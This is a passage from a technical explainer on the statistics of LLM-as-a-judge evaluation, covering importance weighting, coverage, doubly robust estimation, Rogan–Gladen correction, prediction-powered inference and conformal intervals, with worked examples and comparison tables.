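The paper's other reason is low logger coverage, meaning that base seldom writes what the candidate typically would. A response counts as typical of the candidate if its per-token probability under the candidate is above a cut-off that 90 percent of the candidate's own responses meet. Coverage is the share of logged responses that meet the same cut-off. It was 49 percent for the parallel-universe prompt, 26 percent for the unhelpful policy and 19 percent for premium. The paper advises against reweighting when coverage is below 70 percent.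 The clone reached 80 percent, although an exact copy should reach 90 by construction, which is another sign of error in the probabilities. Finding the cut-off also requires responses from the candidate, so a team that can measure coverage this way can usually use Direct estimation instead.

The authors connect coverage to precision through a lower bound on the standard error of a weighted estimate:

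SE ≥ (σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²).

- σ/√n is the label noise, with σ the smallest standard deviation of the label for a fixed prompt and response.
- α/√β is the coverage penalty. α is the share of the candidate's responses in the typical region, here 0.9, and β is the share of logged responses there, which is the coverage.
- √(1 + χ²) is the shape mismatch. It equals 1 if both policies spread their responses over the typical region in the same way, and grows as they differ.

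In the parcel example, if the typical region contains only the link, then α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and χ² = 0, so the standard error is at least 1.79σ/√n. The proof starts from the variance of W × Y, keeps only the part due to label noise inside the typical region, and expresses the average squared weight there as (α²/β)(1 + χ²).

The paper reports an overall inflation factor for each Arena policy. If that factor is the product of the coverage penalty and the shape mismatch, dividing it by the penalty gives the mismatch.

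| Policy | Coverage | Coverage penalty | Reported factor | Implied shape mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clone | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| parallel universe prompt | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 | 47 |
| premium | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 | 12 |
| unhelpful | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 | 21 |

Low coverage accounts for at most a factor of two in the inflation. Most of the inflation comes from the mismatch inside the typical region, and the policy with the best coverage after the clone has the largest factor. The 70 percent gate is therefore a poor guide to precision by itself, since a candidate could pass it and still have weights too uneven to use.

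The bound also fits the Arena estimators less well than the paper suggests. It concerns weighted labels, but these estimators weight calibrated judge scores. A judge at temperature 0 gives a fixed response nearly the same score each time, so σ and the bound are both close to zero. Uneven weights still make the estimates noisy because W × R varies across responses, but the proof drops that part of the variance. The bound also does not apply to estimates that use smoothed weights, because those weights no longer equal the ratio π′/π0.

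### The simulation of response length

Landesberg and Narayan ran a simulation with exact weights to separate coverage from errors in the probabilities. Their artificial policies write sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a 1,000-token vocabulary, and the candidate favours high-reward tokens slightly, moderately or strongly. For moderate and strong shifts, coverage fell from above 80 percent at 25 tokens to below 1 percent at 400. The weighted estimate's error rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while Direct estimation's error stayed near 0.01. Coverage stayed above 70 percent beyond 100 tokens only for the slight shift.

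The collapse occurs because each response's weight is a product of per-token ratios. If the log ratio averages −0.03 per token, a typical 300-token response has a weight of e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. Since the weights must average 1, a few rare responses must have enormous weights, and most logs contain none of those responses.

In the simulation, however, the reward depends only on the first token. An analyst who knew this could weight by that token's ratio alone, and response length would not hurt the estimate. The paper concludes that no estimator can overcome the precision floor, but the simulation supports this only for weights computed over the whole response. The paper's practical advice still holds for open-ended text, because nobody knows in advance which tokens matter.

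### Smoothed weights and the logging policy's mean

Poor coverage does not fully explain why *calibrated* weighting fails, because smoothing removes most of the variance. A further explanation, which Landesberg and Narayan do not give, follows from their figures. When weights average 1,

weighted mean of R = plain mean of R + covariance of W and R,

and the covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of W times that of R in magnitude. An effective sample size of 95.4 percent means a variance of 1/0.954 − 1 = 0.048, or a standard deviation of 0.22. In Sood's sample, the labels had a standard deviation of 0.23 and a correlation with the judge of about 0.4, so calibrated rewards should have a standard deviation of about 0.09.

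| Policy | Smoothed effective sample size | Standard deviation of the weights | Largest possible distance from the base policy's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| clone | 99.0% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| parallel universe prompt | 95.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| premium | 82.1% | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| unhelpful | 84.6% | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The candidates' estimates all lie within about 0.04 of the base policy's mean, whatever the candidates are like. In Sood's sample, the unhelpful policy's labels averaged 0.645 below the base policy's. Smoothing shrinks that gap to at most 0.04, so small errors in the weights can change how the policies rank.

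The mixing step can make this worse because it minimises variance without regard to bias. Suppose half the logged replies have a reward of 0.6 and the other half 0.9. Equal weights give 0.75, the correct mean for the logging policy π0. Weights of 1.2 and 0.8 make every weighted reward 0.72, so the variance is zero and these weights satisfy the criterion best whichever candidate is being evaluated. Weights that fall as the reward rises move the estimate below the logging policy's mean, even for a candidate that is better than the logging policy. This could account for ranking accuracy slightly below 50 percent.

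The small typical error of calibrated weighting fits this explanation. It is 0.025 in the results table, about the same as the 0.026 for Direct estimation with length, and the paper attributes an 84 percent reduction to smoothing. But the typical error leaves out the unhelpful policy, and the remaining policies all have values close to the base policy's. An estimator that returned the base policy's mean for every candidate would also have a small error.

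Smoothing can flatten the differences between policies even when the probabilities are perfect. This weakens the paper's argument that unreliable probabilities cannot be the whole problem because smoothing would then have improved the ranking more. The poor ranking after smoothing does not show how much of the failure is due to coverage.

### Why the doubly robust estimator matched Direct estimation

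Landesberg and Narayan expected the doubly robust estimator to do best because it uses both logged and fresh responses. They conclude that poor coverage left it relying almost entirely on the fresh ones. Their implementation had much the same effect. It uses the residual R − q, where R is the reward from the calibrator fitted to all the labels and q is the reward from a calibrator fitted without the response's own fold, so the residual is only the difference between two fits of the same curve.

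That residual carries almost no information about the candidate, however good the coverage is. Raw weights made it noisy and lowered ranking accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Smoothed weights kept it small, so the estimator was nearly the same as Direct estimation. A stronger test would weight the residuals Y − f on labelled logged responses, which could correct a transport error if the weights were good. The Arena results do not show how well that would work.

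### Where reweighting may still work

Landesberg and Narayan name three settings where reweighting may remain viable: short outputs, small changes to a policy, and choices among a few tools. This is their judgement, since their real-data experiments all involve generated text or code. The simulation supports the first two, but the clone, an exact copy of the logging policy, casts doubt on small changes. Its raw weights fail the paper's checks, which require an effective sample size of at least 30 percent and tails light enough for a finite variance. If token probabilities from a hosting service make an exact copy fail, a slightly changed prompt will probably fail too. The shop can easily test for this by computing the logging policy's probabilities twice for the same responses and checking that the ratios are close to 1.

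Choices among tools avoid most of these problems. Suppose the shop's assistant first picks one of four actions (answer, look up the order, refund or pass to a person) and then writes a message. The logging policy picks them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the candidate with 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The software can record these probabilities when the action is chosen, so teacher forcing is unnecessary. If both policies write the message in the same way after picking an action, the message's probabilities cancel, and the weight is the candidate's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's. The largest weight is 2, and the effective sample size is 89 percent of the number of logged responses.

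This works only if the logging policy chooses at random, with some probability for every action that the candidate might take. If it never passes a customer to a person, no weight can recover what would have happened if it had. The weights also multiply over a long chain of choices, as they do over a long text. With ten independent choices like this one per conversation, the effective sample size falls to about 31 percent of the actual sample size, and with fifty to 0.3 percent.

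Bounds are another option when a change affects only some messages. Suppose the new instructions apply to 5 percent of messages and leave replies to the rest unchanged. If those unchanged replies average 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, the candidate's value lies between 0.703, if every changed reply scores 0, and 0.753, if every one scores 1. This method needs no weights, but the shop has to be sure that the new instructions do not alter the other replies.

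### Withdrawal from the software

Landesberg and Narayan changed the project's advice as these results came in. In the documentation for an early release, they described combining logs with fresh responses as the "most accurate" mode. They recommended an ensemble of doubly robust estimators for production and made it the default for that mode. On Arena, this kind of ensemble ordered 92.1 percent of pairs correctly with length as a covariate, 2.3 points below Direct estimation. In later documentation, they recommended Direct estimation whenever fresh responses are possible, and the weighted estimators only for users who need them and whose overlap diagnostics look healthy.

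The current *CJE* documentation describes reweighting logged outputs to simulate another policy as a separate problem, off-policy evaluation, and directs users who need it to the frozen 0.3 releases. The software still accepts weights that correct for unequal labelling rates. The analyst can know those rates from the sampling plan, whereas weights between two language models depend on hundreds of token probabilities per response.

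## Other ways to correct judge scores

Calibration converts each judge score into an expected label. Statisticians have other ways to combine many cheap judge scores with a few trusted labels. These methods differ mainly in what they assume stays the same between the labelled responses and the new ones.

### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

Epidemiologists encountered this problem when they used imperfect screening tests to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

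Suppose the shop's specialists now decide only whether a reply solved the customer's problem, and the judge makes the same yes-or-no decision. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of good replies that it passes. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of bad replies that it fails. If a share θ of the replies is good, the judge passes a share

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

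θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With p = 0.55, Se = 0.75 and Sp = 0.66, the estimate is 0.21/0.41 = 0.51. The denominator is Youden's J, the measure of judge quality from the programming audit. The formula divides any error in p by J, so an error of 0.02 in p becomes an error of 0.05 in the estimate.

The shop also has to estimate Se and Sp, and the formula magnifies those errors too. With 100 randomly chosen labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, even with unlimited judge scores. The plain average of the same 100 labels has a standard error of 0.05. In general, if R² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels, the correction multiplies the variance of the plain average by

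(1 − R²)/R².

The judge therefore helps only if R² is above one half, and here it is 0.17. Lee and colleagues derived an equivalent condition and tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, against it on Chatbot Arena comparisons. None met it, so using human labels alone would have been more precise. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark.

The correction has little effect when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. The formula leaves a raw rate of 20 percent unchanged, but it lowers a raw rate of 5 percent to about 2 percent, because false positives make up much of a low rate. The study's main conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

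The formula fails when a judge checks for rare faults and flags none. In the main batch of production conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing, although it had caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. With p = 0, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so it cannot estimate how many faults the judge missed.

### A comparison on preference pairs

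Landesberg and Narayan compared the correction with their own method on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses. People had preferred the first response in 50.5 percent of the pairs. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and both methods used the same label budgets, data splits and random seeds. The test covered three policies, called verbose, terse and contrarian. The correction needs a yes-or-no verdict, so Landesberg and Narayan used a threshold to turn the judge's score into one, and tried five thresholds.

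| Method | Typical error | Interval coverage | Interval half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.004 | 96.4% | 0.015 |
| Rogan–Gladen, threshold 0.5 | 0.063 | 95.6% | 0.135 |
| Rogan–Gladen, best threshold (0.6) | 0.061 | 98.9% | 0.136 |

The authors give two reasons for the gap. The judge's J averaged about 0.41, so the correction more than doubled every error, and the threshold discarded the difference between a narrow preference and a strong one.

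The result reverses when the labelled pairs and the test pairs contain different shares of wins for the first response. In a further experiment, the authors kept the test share at about 0.51 and varied the labelled share. Calibration underestimated the true value by 0.14 when the labelled share was 0.30 and overestimated it by 0.14 when the labelled share was 0.70. The average bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.007 in absolute value throughout.

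### What each method holds fixed

Calibration learns Pr(Y | S), the chance that a response is good given its score, and applies it to new responses. The Rogan–Gladen correction learns Pr(S | Y), the chance of each verdict given that the response is good or bad. Bayes' rule connects the two:

Pr(Y=1 | S) / Pr(Y=0 | S) = [Pr(S | Y=1) / Pr(S | Y=0)] × [Pr(Y=1) / Pr(Y=0)].

If the share of good responses changes, the last ratio changes too, so at least one of the other two must change. Unless the judge is perfect, at most one of the two methods' assumptions can then hold.

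When the judge's error rates stay fixed, the error of the calibrated estimate has a simple form. Good responses have a higher average calibrated reward than bad ones, and the difference equals R², the share of the label variance that the calibrator explains. Raising the share of good responses by 0.10 therefore raises the estimate by only 0.10 × R². The resulting error is

(labelled share − new share) × (1 − R²).

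A better candidate policy changes the share of good responses. Suppose half of the logging policy's responses are good and the judge has the error rates given above. The judge passes 54.5 percent of these responses, and the calibrator assigns a reward of 0.69 to passed responses and 0.27 to failed ones. The table shows two candidates that could differ from the logging policy.

| Candidate | Judge passes | True value | Calibration | Rogan–Gladen |
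|---|---|---|---|---|
| writes more good replies, and the judge errs at the same rates | 58.6% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| writes more of the replies that the judge passes, each worth the same as before | 70.0% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

For the first candidate, calibration shrinks a true improvement of 0.10 to less than 0.02. The same formula fits GPT-4o mini's failed audit on the programming tasks, where J was 0.05 and the calibrator missed the whole difference in pass rates. For the second candidate, the correction exaggerates the improvement about sixfold. The shop can learn which kind of candidate it has only from labels collected in a transport audit.

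The formula also suggests that the ninefold difference in interval width needs further explanation. The labelled shares of 0.30 and 0.70 differ from the test share by 0.21 and 0.19, so biases of 0.14 imply that the continuous score explained between a quarter and a third of the variance in preferences. If both methods use the same random labels, the large-sample formulas then predict Rogan–Gladen intervals about 2.7 times as wide as the calibrated ones. A ninefold difference would require a correlation of about 0.97 between scores and preferences. Something else in the set-up probably favoured calibration. For example, the authors may have drawn the labelled pairs to match the test set's share of wins, which would have removed much of the noise from the calibrated estimates.

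### Reusing error rates across policies

If Se and Sp are the same for every policy, the shop can estimate them once and apply them to all its candidates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered biology questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large was one of the judges.

| Estimate of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Value | 95% interval |
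|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

With shared error rates, the estimated difference is (p₁ − p₂)/J, so the correction can enlarge the raw difference but cannot change its sign. A shared calibrator based on yes-or-no verdicts has the same limitation, because it is a straight line. Qwen's J was 0.382, and −0.127/0.382 reproduces the −0.33 in the table. Gemma's J was only 0.094, so the judge was close to useless on the better model's answers.

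Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. The biology results would have failed this check because the interval for the difference in J excluded zero. The mathematics results would have passed, since that interval included zero. But the shared correction still estimated a difference of −0.089 between the models, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was +0.003. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence, as with a small transport audit. The check also needs labels for both models, so sharing the correction saves fewer labels.

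Separate error rates remove this bias but add noise. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena with separate labels for each, using 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, raw verdicts never ranked all six correctly, while corrected verdicts did in 37 percent of splits. With GPT-4.1, correction reduced the share of splits with a fully correct ranking from 86 percent for raw verdicts to 46 percent.

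### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023 for any setting with many predictions and few true outcomes. It starts from the average prediction and adds the average error on the labelled sample. PPI and the augmented estimator are both versions of one formula:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ h(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yⱼ − h(Sⱼ)].

As before, n is the number of scored responses and m is the number of labelled ones. Any h chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate if the labels are a random sample from the same policy.

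- PPI uses the raw score, h(S) = S.
- PPI++, a later version, uses h(S) = λS and picks the weight λ that gives the smallest variance.
- The efficient estimator uses h(S) = E[Y | S], the average label at each score.
- The augmented estimator fits that average by isotonic regression and uses out-of-fold predictions in the second sum.

When scores are plentiful, the variance is close to Var(Y − h(S))/m, which is smallest when h is the average label at each score. The efficient estimator therefore has the lowest variance of the family in large samples, and the augmented estimator comes close to it if the isotonic curve is close to that average.

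With a yes-or-no judge, every possible h is a straight line, and the formula reduces to

V̂ = mean label + λ × (new pass rate − pass rate on the labelled sample).

Fiedler shows that setting λ = 1/J turns this into the Rogan–Gladen correction, so the methods differ only in how much weight they give the judge. The next table uses the judge with Se = 0.75 and Sp = 0.66, 100 labels and unlimited judge scores. The last column assumes that 30 percent of the labelled replies and 51 percent of the new ones are good, and that the judge's error rates are the same for both.

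| Method | λ | Standard error, matching samples | Bias, different shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.050 | −0.21 |
| Calibration, PPI++ or efficient estimator | about 0.4 | 0.046 | −0.18 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.054 | −0.12 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.4 | 0.111 | 0 |

A larger weight protects more against a change in the share of good replies, but raising it beyond about 0.4 also makes the estimate noisier. PPI with raw verdicts is slightly less precise here than an estimate that ignores the judge. Calibration has a smaller typical error than Rogan–Gladen until the two shares differ by about 0.12, but its confidence interval would be misleading at much smaller differences.

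In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this order of precision for yes-or-no labels in large samples. Maximum likelihood, which estimates θ, Se and Sp jointly from all the data, is as precise in this setting as PPI++ and the efficient estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained form of maximum likelihood.

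They also tested the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, independently of the *CJE* project. They used three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, each between Claude Opus 4 and another model. In each of 1,000 random splits, the methods could use 10 percent of the human labels.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
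| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals were about three times as wide as those of the best methods, close to the ratio of 2.7 calculated above. But with 41 to 49 labels, the usual interval around the plain average would be only 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, do not seem to have improved on the human labels alone. In theory, the efficient methods cannot do worse than the human labels alone, but with so few labels, the error in estimating the weight or the curve can outweigh a small gain.

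A fitted curve can help more when the judge gives numerical scores. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a judge gave ratings of 1, 2 or 3, and the true average quality did not rise evenly between them. All the corrected methods kept their stated coverage. Methods that fitted a curve or a separate average for each rating gave the narrowest intervals, while PPI++, which is restricted to a straight line, gave wider ones. This supports using isotonic regression for judges with an uneven scale. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no direct counterpart for continuous labels, so to use it the shop would have to divide its grades into categories and estimate how often the judge mistakes each category for each of the others.

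For very small samples, Arawjo modifies PPI++ by pulling the estimated λ towards a more stable target and accounting for the remaining uncertainty about λ. His software also applies PPI to nine common hypothesis tests, including rank-based tests. He finds that false positives from uncorrected numerical scores are often most frequent when judge and human raters agree almost perfectly, probably because such a judge adds little noise, so even a small systematic bias becomes statistically significant.

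Like the augmented estimator, PPI and the efficient estimator correct judge scores only for the policy that supplied the labels. Chen and colleagues leave shifts between labelled and new responses to future work. Landesberg and Narayan see their main contribution as reusing one calibrator for several policies and testing whether the reuse is sound.

### Raters who differ from the users

All these corrections assume that the available raters represent the people whose opinions matter. But a shop might have grades mostly from younger raters and want to know what all its customers would think. It could instruct the judge to answer as a particular kind of person, called a persona, but the judge may imitate that group badly. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses this problem by using doubly robust methods to combine persona-based judgements with human ratings.

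One method weights each labelled residual by the rater's group's share of the intended users divided by its share of the labelled sample. Suppose the persona judge rates replies 0.10 higher than older customers do and matches younger customers on average. Older customers gave 20 percent of the labels but make up half of the customers. The unweighted average residual is 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.02. Weighting older raters by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 gives the right correction, −0.05. As with logged responses, either the weights or the predictions have to be right, and neither helps with a group that gave no labels and that the persona imitates badly.

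### Predicting single responses

Some methods estimate the quality of a single response. A regression can predict the response's label from the judge's score and other features, and conformal prediction can put an interval around that prediction.

1. Fit a predictor, then apply it to labelled responses that the fit did not use.
2. Sort the absolute errors. With 99 labels and a target of 90 percent, take the 90th smallest error, c.
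3. For a new response, report the prediction plus or minus c.

If the new response comes from the same population as the held-out ones, the interval contains its label at least 90 percent of the time, even if the predictor is poor. The guarantee holds on average over responses, so intervals for Spanish replies could miss the label more often. It can fail for a new policy, because that policy's responses come from a different population.

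Averaging the intervals for single responses gives an interval for a policy's value that is much wider than necessary. If errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.20, c is about 0.33, and scoring more responses does not reduce it. Averaging the lower and upper limits over 2,000 responses would therefore give an interval of plus or minus 0.33 for the policy's value. The interval for the mean in the earlier example, with 100 labels, was plus or minus 0.035.

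The two aims can also favour different predictors. Suppose predictor A's errors average zero and have a spread of 0.20, while predictor B's average 0.05 too high and have a spread of 0.15. B is more accurate on a single response, with a typical error of 0.16 against 0.20 for A. But when the shop estimates the policy's mean, B's bias of 0.05 remains however many responses it scores, whereas A's error comes only from sampling and shrinks as the shop scores more.

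The shop can still use a good per-response predictor to estimate a mean by using it as h in the formula above. The labelled residuals then remove B's average error, and because B's errors vary less than A's, the corrected estimate is more precise than the one from A. A conformal interval is more useful for deciding which replies a specialist should check before they go out.

### Choosing a method

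| Situation | Suitable method | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores, and every policy has its own labels | Augmented estimator, or PPI++ if labels are few | A random sample from each policy |
| Yes-or-no judge, and every policy has its own labels | PPI++, efficient estimator or maximum likelihood | A random sample from each policy |
| Many candidates, and a given score is worth the same under each | Shared calibrator with a transport audit | A sample from the logging policy and audit labels from each candidate |
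| The share of good responses differs from the labelled data, but the judge's error rates do not | Rogan–Gladen, if J is high | Enough good and bad examples, plus a check of J for each policy |
| The judge explains little of the variation in labels | Average of the labels, without the judge | A random sample from each policy |
| The raters differ from the intended users | Doubly robust weighting | Labels from every important group of users |
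| A decision about one response | Conformal interval | Held-out labels from the same population |
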